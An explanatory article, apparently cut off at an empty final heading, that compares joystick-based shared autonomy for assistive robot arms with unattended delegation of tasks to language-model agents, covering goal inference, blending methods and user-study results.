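# Continuous User Input in Shared Autonomy and Unattended Delegation to Software Agents

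## What separates shared autonomy from unattended delegation?

Shared autonomy is a way of controlling a robot in which the person and the robot act together on one task, and the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. In unattended delegation, a person gives a software agent a task and doesn't watch or answer it while it takes many actions. The agents discussed here are language models that use tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database, and choose each action after seeing the result of the last. In both arrangements, the person knows what they want and the machine has to work it out. The two differ in how much more the person tells the machine after the work begins.

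In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a way to help people who cannot lift a fork to feed themselves. The user steers a commercial assistive robot arm with a joystick to pick up one of three bites of food on a plate. The 23 participants were able-bodied. The arm can move in six ways, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so lining up the fork by hand requires a lot of switching between modes. The robot starts helping before it has any sign of which bite the user wants, because turning the fork to the right angle and moving it closer to the plate is useful for all three. When the user pushes left, the left-hand bite becomes the more likely target, and the arm moves towards it. If the arm goes too far, the user sees this and pushes back.

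*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical office worker who asks an agent for a quarterly report and leaves. The agent takes 30 actions to build a table on calendar quarters, but the worker meant fiscal quarters. In this example, one question at the second step could have prevented all of that wasted work.

Shared autonomy with robots is much older than unattended delegation to software agents. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to space robotics in the early 1990s. Both terms describe schemes between manual teleoperation and full autonomy, and researchers have often used them interchangeably. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices are still the most common input. The autonomous part of these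 systems is changing faster. In *Assistron* (2026), for example, the user's commands steer a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

### Goal estimates and goal errors

Either kind of assistant has a goal estimate, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want. In the fork system these are explicit numbers, one for each bite, which the software updates from the joystick up to 50 times a second. In a language model, they are implicit in what the agent does. An agent that starts adding up January to March has given nearly all the probability to calendar quarters, whether or not its output mentions the alternative. Settling on one reading like this seems to be ordinary behaviour. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper on the short waits that agents impose on their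 users, notes that language models frequently fill gaps in an instruction on their own, and cites research on generated charts in which the models made consequential choices that users did not notice.

The correction loop is the cycle in which the assistant acts, the person sees the effect and responds, and the assistant revises its estimate of the goal. With the fork, this cycle repeats for as long as the person holds the joystick. The horizon is the number of actions between receiving a task and finishing it. In the report example, the first cycle isn't complete until the work is done, so the loop is as long as the horizon.

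An agent makes a goal error when it pursues something the user did not want, even if it carries out every step correctly. The calendar-quarter table is a goal error even if all its sums are right. An execution error is a step that fails or that is wrong by the agent's own understanding of the task. If the agent had picked fiscal quarters but counted one region twice, that would have been an execution error. For the fork, heading for the wrong bite on the plate is a goal error, and missing the bite it was heading for is an execution error.

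The user's absence matters more for goal errors than for execution errors. Agents can find many of their execution errors alone, because a query returns an error message, a test fails, or two totals don't match. The calendar-quarter table is internally consistent, so it will pass every check the agent can run against its own reading of the task. Sometimes the agent can still find the answer in existing files. Last quarter's report, for example, may be in a shared folder with fiscal quarters in its headings. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes this in its model of delegated work, where an agent can settle a missing requirement by searching existing records or asking the human.

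A user's objection often doesn't reveal which kind of error has occurred. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that feedback can concern one particular action, a mistaken inference about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help, and that a system should not treat these as interchangeable. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *SWE-chat*, a large collection of real sessions with coding agents. One user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands; the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Another user replied to a report of a successful fix by saying that the feature was still broken. The first looks like a goal error and the second like an execution error, though both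 users were telling the agent only that it had got something wrong. Joystick input can be ambiguous in the same way. In an object-grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, one user sometimes pushed against the robot's help even when it was the help the system would have given had it known the true goal, because the user disagreed with how the robot was getting to the object.

Goal errors are most likely when a task is underspecified, meaning its instruction omits information needed to do what the user wants. Gulati and colleagues sort the missing information into the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), constraints (rules or thresholds) and context (background knowledge of the field). The agent can succeed despite some gaps. Others lead to failure, or to output that is valid but not what the user intended, like the quarterly report.

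People also change their minds during a task, although the fork system assumes that the person wants the same bite throughout. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label sessions and found that users redirected the goal midway in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and in 8% of the rest. A goal estimate that was right at the start can therefore become wrong later, and an agent with no correction loop is unlikely to notice.

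### Actions per user input

Shared autonomy and unattended delegation fit on one scale, the number of actions per user input. If a task takes *N* actions and the user supplies *k* inputs along the way, this number is *N*/*k*.

Direct teleoperation has a count of one, because the arm does only what the joystick commands and stops when the person stops pushing. Shared autonomy has a slightly higher count, because the arm can keep moving while the joystick rests. Some participants in the grasping study came to work this way, letting the robot do most of the movement and pushing the joystick only to correct it. The count makes sense only for actions of a size that a person would recognise, such as reaching towards the plate. If each of the 50 control steps per second were an action, a two-second rest would count as 100 actions.

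An assistant that a person uses turn by turn comes next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight actions per prompt where the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 where Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. A typical session had about four prompts. The ratio is similar in the *SWE-chat* data, which contain 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or just under nine calls per prompt. These data are a useful check because different people gathered them, from open-source developers, although more than two thirds of the data also come from Claude Code.

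Unattended delegation has one user input, so *k* is one and the measure equals the horizon. Gulati and colleagues used test tasks that take 6 to 20 actions for calling online tools, 6 to 49 for work in a simulated company, and 1 to 121 for repairing code, counting each tool call or agent message as one action. These ranges overlap with the interactive ones. A long turn in a supervised coding session can contain more actions than a whole delegated task, so no particular number of actions separates supervision from delegation.

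An average can also hide a long, harmful gap between user inputs. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who inspects the work and asks for changes, usually in about seven messages. One of its longest runs had 27 user messages and over 1,000 agent steps, or roughly 37 steps per message. If all the messages had come in the first 100 steps, the average would be the same, but the agent would have worked alone for more than 900 steps. It is therefore useful to check the longest gap between inputs as well as the average.

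Why count actions and not minutes? Robotics has an older measure that uses time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect tolerance (*NT*) by how a robot's effectiveness falls after the user stops paying attention: it is the time that passes before effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. With *IE* for the effort of interacting with the robot, the share of the user's time that the robot demands is

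*IE* / (*IE* + *NT*).

For a teleoperated robot, neglect tolerance (*NT*) is close to zero and the share is close to one. But a designer can raise neglect tolerance by making the robot slower, which benefits no one. Software has the reverse problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that a more capable model may finish the same work in less time, so a shorter turn doesn't necessarily mean less autonomy. Counting actions mostly avoids both distortions.

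Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, so that every measure of its current effectiveness looks good while its real progress is negative. Users in their experiments often spotted such dead ends before the robot did. An agent filling in a calendar-quarter table for the quarterly report has the same problem, but no user is watching to spot it.

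Other scales measure who is in charge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, and treats autonomy as the developers' choice of how far to design the agent to act without the user. That scale is probably better for deciding what to permit, but it does not directly measure how much work the agent does between one piece of evidence about the goal and the next, which is what the correction loop depends on.

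### What else differs between the arrangements

A high number of actions per input does not necessarily indicate a problem, because some inputs contain more information than others. In Anthropic's coding sessions, each prompt from users whom its classifier rated as experts led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. Differences in tasks and users explain part of this gap. With controls for such differences, the number of actions rose 9% with each step on a five-point expertise scale, or about 40% from bottom to top. The remaining gap is consistent with the idea that an agent can do more with a precise instruction. The table lists this and the other differences. Its entries describe typical cases, and each has exceptions that are easy to find.

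| | Shared autonomy | Assistant used turn by turn | Unattended delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the user supplies evidence | Almost continuously, while steering | Once per turn | Once, at the start |
| How long a correction takes to arrive | About as long as a person takes to react | Seconds to minutes | Until the user returns: minutes, hours or overnight |
| Actions that pass meanwhile | Part of one movement | About 10, sometimes over 100 | Often the whole task |
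| How much one input says | Very little: a direction | A sentence or a page | A good deal, with gaps |
| Set of possible goals | Small and in view | Large, narrowed by the project and earlier turns | Large, and nobody has listed it |
| Whether actions can be undone | Mostly, until the robot touches something | Mostly, if the user keeps old versions | Mostly, but sent messages and payments stay sent |

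The delay in the last column is partly deliberate. Of 20 deployed agents that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined in detail, only five had to respond in real time. Five ran as background processes, and some systems collected requests and handled them hourly or overnight. An agent that asks a question may also have to wait for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes that several agents share one person who is available only occasionally, so a question stays pending while the agent continues with work that does not depend on the answer.

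How much information a user must supply depends on how many goals are possible. Picking one of three equally likely bites takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which a few rough pushes can supply. A written request for a report contains far more information but can still lack the one bit that distinguishes fiscal from calendar quarters. The robot side of the table is simpler than real life, though. Javdani and colleagues point out that many robot tasks have a continuum of goals, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, which users could not specify exactly.

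Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversible actions are surely spread unevenly across tasks, since an agent that sends emails to customers will take many and an agent that drafts reports may take none. If they were spread evenly, that rate per action would give a task of 30 actions about a one in five chance of including at least one. Even when work is reversible, undoing it doesn't recover the time and effort spent. The worker can delete the calendar-quarter table in a second, but has already waited for the agent to take 30 actions.

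Comparing the fork directly with the report therefore mixes up at least six differences, only some of which concern feedback. These differences do not have to occur together. Operators of distant robots have long had to send a command and wait, while a programmer who reads each change as it appears can correct a software agent frequently. It would be premature to blame the software for what goes wrong in the office scene.

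As an agent takes more actions per user input, the user may lose some control over the work. To restore it, the agent might ask a question, or the user might arrange a check-in, a planned pause at which a person reviews the work and may redirect it. The user might also keep a checkpoint, a saved state to which the work can return. Mirsky and colleagues think that shared-autonomy research already has usable rules for part of this, such as when a query is worth making and when a machine should hand back control despite the delay. They add that these rules may fail if an agent misreads the language of a request or a tool has unexpected effects.

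## How does continuous input keep a robot's goal estimate up to date?

The fork system builds on a method that *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) tested on a simpler task. A user moves a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup with two joysticks, then presses a button to close the hand. At each update, the software revises the probability of every goal, then picks the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost.

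### A model of how people steer

The software has the arm's position, a list of the objects, and a rule for how each joystick command would move the arm without any help, but it doesn't have the user's goal. Roboticists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each action changes the state of the world and the decision-maker can see only part of that state. Here the hidden part is the user's goal, which is one item from a short list.

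A push to the left is evidence for the cup only if people who want the cup push left more often than people who want something else. The software therefore needs a model of steering. In the one that Javdani and colleagues use, people tend to choose low-cost inputs but don't always find the best one. The probability that a user makes input *u* is

*P*(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp(−*Q*(*x*, *u*, *g*)) / *Z*(*x*, *g*).

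Here *x* is the position of the arm and *g* is the goal. *Q* is the cost of making input *u* now and continuing towards *g* afterwards. *Z* is the sum of exp(−*Q*) over every input the user could make, so that the probabilities sum to one. If one input's cost is one unit higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times less likely. Many papers also multiply the cost by a "rationality" number β. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) explains that a β of zero describes a user who gives random inputs, and an infinite β describes one who never makes a mistake.

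Designers can learn the costs from recordings of people steering. For the grasping task, the 2015 paper used a much cruder cost, which is the same for every step until the hand is within a set distance of the object and from there falls linearly to zero. The paper presents this only as a baseline and suggests that including collision avoidance in the cost might work better.

Most objects can also be grasped in several places, and a ball in the paper's illustration has 16 possible grasps. When inferring the goal, the software combines the costs of all 16, giving the most weight to the lowest, so moving toward an unusual grasp still counts as evidence that the user wants the ball. When helping, the software moves the robot toward the grasp with the lowest cost.

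### From one push to the next

Bayes' rule turns this model of steering into a goal estimate. After *t* inputs, the probability of a goal is

*P*(*g* | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ) = *P*(*g*) × *P*(*u*₁ | *x*₁, *g*) × … × *P*(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *g*) / *S*.

*P*(*g*) is the probability before any input, and *S* is the sum of the same product over all the goals on the list. With only two goals, *S* cancels out, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the latest push is under one goal as under the other.

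Suppose a table holds a cup and a bowl. The robot assigns an 80% probability to the bowl being the goal, but the user wants the cup, and each push is 1.5 times as likely if the goal is the cup than if it is the bowl. In the cost model, this ratio means that each push wastes about 0.4 more units of cost if the goal is the bowl. The odds for the cup start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each push multiplies them by 1.5.

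| Pushes towards the cup | Odds, cup to bowl | Probability of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 7 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 94% |

The odds pass even at the fourth push and reach about 14 to 1 at the tenth. Because each push multiplies the odds, a much worse starting guess takes only eight more pushes to overturn. If the robot had started out 99% sure that the goal was the bowl, the odds would have passed even at the 12th push.

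The ratio of 1.5 is invented, and in a real scene it changes with the position of the arm. If the cup is directly behind the bowl, a forward push is equally likely under both goals, so the ratio is one and further forward pushes don't change the odds. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, found a related fault in their own predictor. When two goals were in a line, it could not tell which one the user wanted until the hand reached the nearer one, and any slight wobble on the way shifted its estimate towards the farther one.

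The arrangement of objects on the table therefore partly determines how fast a robot can recognise a goal. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, using a simulated user who steered an arm at up to 5 centimetres a second. The robot committed to an object once the estimated probability that it was the user's goal reached 90%. With objects placed at random, this took about 6 seconds when there were two to choose from and 12.5 seconds when there were five. In the most crowded scene, with eight objects to choose from, the robot's final guess was right only 25% of the time. The best layout a search program found raised this to 54%.

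### Fifty samples a second are not fifty decisions

The formula treats each input as separate evidence about the goal, but successive joystick samples are strongly correlated, because a person holding the stick to the left will almost certainly still be holding it there 20 milliseconds later. The fork system updates 50 times a second, so ten updates take a fifth of a second, but that doesn't mean that a user can overturn the robot's guess that fast.

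People also steer in bursts. *Visuo‐manual tracking* (Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2017) starts from experiments in which people following a moving target by hand repeatedly stop responding to new sensory information for 200 to 500 milliseconds. In an experiment described in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, people controlled an unstable dot by tapping a joystick, most often about twice a second. If each "push" in the cup example is one decision by the user, and people make about two decisions a second, four pushes take two seconds and ten take five. This is only a rough guess, since reaching for a cup is different from controlling a dot. Holding the stick steady also gives some new evidence, because the direction to each object changes as the arm moves.

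If a designer ignores the problem, the software might multiply the odds for the cup by 1.5 for each of the 25 samples in half a second. That would raise the odds by a factor of about 25,000, based on what may have been one twitch of the hand. For half a second of steady pushing to count as a single factor of 1.5, each sample would have to multiply the odds by only about 1.016. A designer can get this by scaling down the costs in the model. The estimate then follows the person's decisions, and correcting it takes seconds.

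### How old evidence slows a change of mind

Aronson and Short rewrote the update with logarithms, which turn the long product into a running sum. Each input adds a number to each goal's score, and the scores never fade. Engineers call such a system an integrator, and under constant input its total grows without limit. A user who steers steadily towards the bowl therefore keeps raising the robot's confidence that the bowl is the goal, long after the extra confidence has stopped being useful.

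This does no harm if the goal is fixed, as the method assumes. But if the user changes their mind, new pushes have to cancel out all the earlier ones. In the example in the table above, 20 pushes towards the bowl, each with the same ratio of 1.5, would bring the odds to more than 13,000 to 1 for the bowl. If the user then decided on the cup, it would take 24 pushes towards the cup to make it the more likely goal. After 100 pushes towards the bowl, it would take 104.

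Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old scores by a number *k* between zero and one before adding each new input, so that old evidence fades. With *k* at 0.9 and the same pushes, the odds for the bowl can never rise above about 58 to 1, and seven pushes towards the cup are always enough to overturn them. But the estimate also fades whenever the user rests the stick. If *k* is applied 50 times a second, half a second of rest at a value of 0.9 would erase most of what the robot had inferred. A designer would have to choose *k* to suit how often people change their minds, which the paper leaves to user studies.

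### Only the user's inputs count as evidence

The formula uses the arm's position *x* only as the place from which the user made an input, so the arm's movement doesn't count as evidence. Javdani and colleagues chose this deliberately, because many earlier predictors used only a movement's starting point and current position to work out which goal would make that path efficient.

This shortcut works when the person alone produces the path. In the 2012 experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, a camera tracked the user's arm, so the path came only from the user. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, the robot gives no help until it commits to a goal, so the path until then also comes only from the user.

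Once the robot is helping, the shortcut of inferring the user's goal from the hand's path fails. For example, the hand might start midway between a cup and a bowl that are 40 centimetres apart, with the bowl at 80% probability. The arm then moves 10 centimetres towards the bowl while the user does nothing. That movement is on the direct route to the bowl but would add 20 centimetres to the total path to the cup. A predictor that used the path would therefore raise the bowl's probability, which would move the arm further towards the bowl and raise the probability again. The robot's own movements would keep reinforcing its first guess without any new evidence from the user. If the predictor counts only the user's inputs, the probability stays at 80% until the user touches the stick.

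The rule also discards useful evidence by ignoring the user's silence. A user who watches the arm move to the bowl without objecting is probably content with the bowl, since one who wanted the cup would likely object. But a silent user may just be slow to react, so ignoring silence is the cautious choice.

The robot's movements can still affect the estimate indirectly, because people respond to them. Suppose the user wants the bowl, but the arm swings too far to the right. The user pushes left to correct it, and the software counts the push as evidence for the cup. The model doesn't account for such corrections because it assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest modelling the user and the robot as players in a game. Aronson and Short think the problem is more fundamental, because users keep adapting to whatever the designer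 builds, including any improved model of the user.

### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the robot's list. Their probabilities must sum to one, so if the user wants something that isn't on the list, the probability goes to goals the user doesn't want. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) shows a case in which the user wants to open a drawer, but the robot's list contains only a notepad and some tape. The notepad is next to the drawer, so the robot assigns it a high probability and steers towards it. The user steers towards the drawer, and the arm gets stuck between them.

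More input doesn't help here, because every push towards the drawer fits the notepad better than the tape. Besides comparing the goals with each other, the software would need to check how well the most likely one explains the inputs. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes something close to this, in which the robot separately estimates its confidence in the most likely goal and gives the user more control when that confidence is low.

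### Helping before the goal is clear

With a probability for each goal, the software still has to choose a movement. For every possible movement *a*, it works out the expected remaining cost,

*R*(*b*, *a*, *u*) = Σ *b*(*g*) × *R*(*x*, *a*, *u*, *g*),

and moves in the direction that lowers it fastest. *b*(*g*) is the current probability of goal *g*, and the sum runs over all the goals. *R*(*x*, *a*, *u*, *g*) is the cost of making movement *a* from position *x* and then finishing the task in the best way, if *g* is the goal. It depends on the user's input *u* because the cost includes a penalty for moving differently from the user's command. The resulting motion is roughly what the user commanded plus a pull towards the goals, with each goal pulling in proportion to its probability.

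A robot can help before it knows the user's goal. Suppose the cup is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the bowl is 30 degrees to the right, and the robot only tries to minimize the remaining distance. Each goal then pulls the hand with a strength proportional to its probability. The combined forward pull is 0.87 whatever the probabilities are, on a scale where 1 is the pull of a single certain goal. Only the sideways pull depends on the estimate. With 80% on the bowl, it is 0.3 to the right. If the user wants the cup, the robot favors the wrong goal, but most of its help is still useful.

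If the hand is directly between the two objects, the pulls point in opposite directions, so the net pull is the difference between the two probabilities. It starts at 0.6 towards the bowl, falls below 0.1 after three pushes, switches towards the cup after the fourth, and reaches 0.87 after the tenth. The robot helps less as it becomes less certain of the goal, so the user's command has more effect on the arm's movement when the user most needs it to.

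In one grasping trial in the 2015 paper, before the user touches the joysticks, the arm moves by itself to the position with the lowest expected cost, and the probabilities that each object is the goal don't change. Once the user's joystick input has made one object much more probable than the others, the arm turns the hand to the right angle for grasping it, although the user never asked for a rotation.

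Helping with several goals at once can reduce the user's control. Aronson and Short studied the assistance's pull toward the goals without the user's direct command, and showed that in open space it always draws the arm into the region between them. Once there, the user can move the arm only by changing the goal probabilities, which shift the invisible point where it comes to rest. In their version, the pull grows with distance, so if the cup and bowl are 40 centimetres apart and the bowl has a probability of 80%, the arm settles 32 centimetres from the cup. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through the cruise control. Javdani and colleagues include the user's own command in the motion, which should soften the effect.

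### Predicting one goal, then blending

Most earlier systems picked a single goal before helping. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, gave these systems a common form, which they had first set out in their 2012 paper. The robot predicts the most likely goal, works out how to move towards it, and mixes that movement with the user's command:

robot's movement = (1 − *α*) × *U* + *α* × *P*.

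*U* is the user's command, *P* is the movement the robot predicts for the goal it has picked, and *α* is the robot's share of control, between zero and one. This share depends on the robot's confidence. A "timid" robot increases *α* gradually and never takes over completely, while an "aggressive" one takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

In their experiments, confidence was max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is a distance beyond which the robot gives no help. If *D* is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0 when the hand is 50 centimetres away and 0.75 when it is 10 centimetres away. The formula is easy to compute but ignores almost everything the user has done. It also feeds the robot's own motion back into the calculation, so confidence rises as the arm drifts towards the wrong object.

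The other common measure of confidence is the probability of the most likely goal. In the cup example, a robot that waited for this to reach 90%, as in the simulation by Tung and colleagues, would do nothing for the first eight pushes and start helping at the ninth. It would never carry the arm towards the bowl, since it began with only 80% on the bowl, but it would also provide none of the forward movement that was useful for either object. Participants in the 2015 study could tell the two methods apart at once, because the method that averages over goals helped from the starting position and blending didn't. They finished faster with the averaging method, though they leaned towards preferring blending.

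Averaging two commands can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the robot would choose. If a vase is straight ahead, the user may steer left around it while the robot plans to go right, and the average of the two commands sends the robot into the vase. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that linear blending can turn safe inputs from the user and the robot into an unsafe path.

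Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending cannot trap the user. Some input will always move the arm, unless the robot opposes every possible command with exactly the force needed to cancel it. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the user can move the arm to their goal. The user who wanted the drawer could presumably have moved the arm somewhere else, but still needed to reach the drawer.

Blending is still used, with better ways of setting the robot's share of control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses it when a person steps in to correct a robot running a learned policy. The person gets more control when their command differs from the robot's, when the scene is unlike the robot's training data, or when they push hard. The system doesn't need a list of goals to shift control, because a difference between the two commands is enough.

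The two approaches have also begun to merge. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) update the goal probabilities with the same product of input probabilities as the 2015 method, then feed all of them into a neural network that chooses the robot's share of the blend. They prove, under some assumptions about how useful help is, that the best share falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings become tighter. They also show that using all the probabilities gains nothing over picking one goal when every goal calls for the same amount of help, so the advantage depends on goals that need different amounts, such as a large glass and a small pill bottle.

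### The hindsight assumption

A perfect solution to the POMDP would account for everything the robot might learn later, and would choose some movements partly for what they would reveal. Finding it takes far too much computation for a robot arm in real time. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, or QMDP, which calculates each remaining cost as if the software would learn the true goal at the next step. The formula for the expected remaining cost is therefore an average of the costs of finishing the task with each possible goal already known.

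A robot that plans this way never acts in order to learn. Suppose the hand is again midway between the cup and the bowl, four seconds from each, with 80% on the bowl, and the robot can take one second to ask the user which one they want. If it asks, the expected time is 1 + 4 = 5 seconds. If it moves towards the bowl for half a second and then learns the goal without further delay, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.2 seconds. The robot therefore moves, and it would do so even at 50% each. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting, to be weighed against the time or effort needed to learn it. Under the hindsight assumption this value is always zero, because the robot plans as if it is about to learn the goal anyway.

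This approximation is sensible when a user is at the joystick. Only part of the answer arrives after half a second, but a robot that has gone slightly the wrong way can turn back with little delay. If the user gave no input and the arm went all the way to the bowl before anyone objected, the trip would take 4 seconds when the guess was right and 12 when it was wrong, because the arm would have to cross back to the cup. The average would be 5.6 seconds, so the question would have been worth asking.

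Javdani and colleagues argue that the shortcut is justified because the user provides input at all times, so the robot gains information without seeking it. They cite work in other areas where, under the same condition, the shortcut did about as well as methods that plan to gather information. They also expect being treated as an oracle to frustrate users, and note that a robot using the shortcut will never push against the user just to see how they respond.

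When their software calculates the remaining cost of each goal, it makes the opposite assumption, that the user will stop steering and the robot will finish the job alone. This simplifies the calculation and avoids relying on the model of the user, which may be wrong. The choice is reasonable for estimating costs, but the defence of the hindsight assumption still depends on the user continuing to steer. If the user lets go of the stick when the bowl's estimated probability of being the goal is 80%, the estimate stays there and the arm keeps moving towards the bowl until the user pushes again.

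## Does continuous input correct wrong guesses in practice?

In user studies, people who keep steering usually get the object they want, even if the robot first guesses wrong. They have much more trouble if that object isn't on the robot's list of goals, or if the robot has too large a share of control for them to overcome. Javdani and colleagues tested their method in three studies, on feeding, grasping objects and wrapping gifts.

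### Grasping and feeding

The grasping study compared averaging, which helps with every goal at once, with blending, which helps only with the most likely one. Ten people with robotics experience picked up three objects once with each method. With averaging they finished faster and moved the joysticks less, but they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". Their mean preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer averaging), though with ten people this could be chance.

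The researchers measured time and joystick movement, so the study doesn't show how often the arm started towards the wrong object or how long users took to turn it back. There were only four failures, two with each method, and none happened because the arm kept going to the wrong object. Each time, the user closed the hand too early or knocked the object over.

Feeding is harder because the user has to point the fork down before moving it over the plate. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 of the 23 participants. Each made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, averaging and full autonomy. Except under full autonomy, participants first said aloud which of the three bites they wanted, so the researchers could check whether they got it.

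Participants succeeded more often with averaging than with direct control or blending. An attempt with averaging took a mean of 18.5 seconds. With blending, the robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average. By then the user had usually finished turning the fork, which was the tedious part, and blending was no faster than direct control. For 69% of the time with blending, the predictor's confidence was too low for the robot to help.

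The 69% figure is partly due to measuring confidence by distance, but a better measure would have had the same difficulty early on, because all three bites need the same rotation and a push that turns the fork gives no evidence about which one the user wants. With averaging, the robot turned the fork anyway, and eight of the 22 participants never had to switch control modes.

Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, but the robot chose the bite itself. One participant called it the fastest and easiest method but said that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". If people want each of the three bites equally often, a robot that chooses without any input will pick the wrong one two times in three. The success rate doesn't count these errors, because participants named no bite under full autonomy, so success presumably meant spearing whichever bite the robot had chosen.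 Even with that advantage, full autonomy succeeded slightly less often than averaging, although the difference was not significant. Javdani and colleagues attribute the difference to users correcting small errors in the fork's position.

### A robot that stops watching

Within robotics, the gift-wrapping study comes closest to comparing committing to a guess with continuing to take input. A person and a two-armed robot called HERB worked on the same row of four boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped it. To stay out of the way, the robot had to predict which box the person would go to next and work on a different one. It based its predictions on the person's hand movements, tracked by a camera, rather than on joystick input.

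Twenty-eight people worked with three versions of the robot, and the researchers left out two who didn't follow the instructions. One version stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The committing version watched until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's next box, chose a different one, and ignored the person until it had finished stamping. The updating version kept revising its estimate and could change course mid-movement.

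| | Fixed order | Committing | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. Everyone did one trial with each version. Eight people had a collision only with the committing robot, and nobody had one only with the updating robot. If the two were equally prone to collisions, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 128 experiments. But the collisions were brief, taking up 0.44% of the time with the committing robot, or about a quarter of a second per trial.

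The results for idling are weaker. People waited an average of 0.46 seconds with the updating robot and 1.62 seconds with the fixed-order one. Javdani and colleagues say their method reduces idle time compared with robots that predict and then act, but only the difference from the fixed-order robot was significant. The whole job also took about five seconds longer with the updating robot than with the committing one.

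The committing robot probably acted on each guess for about 12 seconds without taking new input, since the fixed-order version used the same motion planner and needed about that long per box. That was long enough for a wrong or outdated guess to make the two hands collide in almost a third of trials. A threshold above 50% would probably have prevented some of these collisions, but the wait before each stamp would have been longer.

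The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because the updating robot also used a different motion planner and moved more slowly, and a slow arm is easier to avoid. A cleaner test would use the same planner for both robots and turn off updating in one. The study also provides little evidence about how wrong guesses damage the user's own work, because the robot had a separate job. A wrong guess could put the robot in the person's way, but it couldn't make the robot wrap the wrong present.

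### When the robot has the wrong position or the wrong list

In the feeding study, the camera sometimes got a bite's location slightly wrong. When the user pushed the fork towards the real bite, the robot pulled it back to the mistaken position. This was an execution error, since the robot had the right goal. The method gave the user no way to correct it, because a push could change the probability of each bite but not its stored coordinates. Some users managed to adjust the fork anyway. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such struggles and reduce its help.

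A missing goal causes more trouble when the robot must choose from a fixed list. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, asked 18 people to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. One version of the robot had a list containing only the two front objects. People did significantly worse with its help than with a plain joystick, and they rated their frustration at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the joystick. One participant thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The arm was alternating between the two listed objects while the user pushed towards the third.

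The robot's measure of confidence made this worse. It was weighted 0.7 on how close the hand was to an object and 0.3 on whether the user was pushing towards it. With the hand right beside the wrong object, even a full push directly away would leave the confidence at about 0.4 out of 1. Belsare and colleagues say that users could override the robot only because the software capped its share of control at 80%. That cap left users little margin, because at 80% a user pushing straight against an equally strong robot command would be overpowered, and would have to bring the robot's confidence down before the arm turned round.

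### Goals that nobody listed in advance

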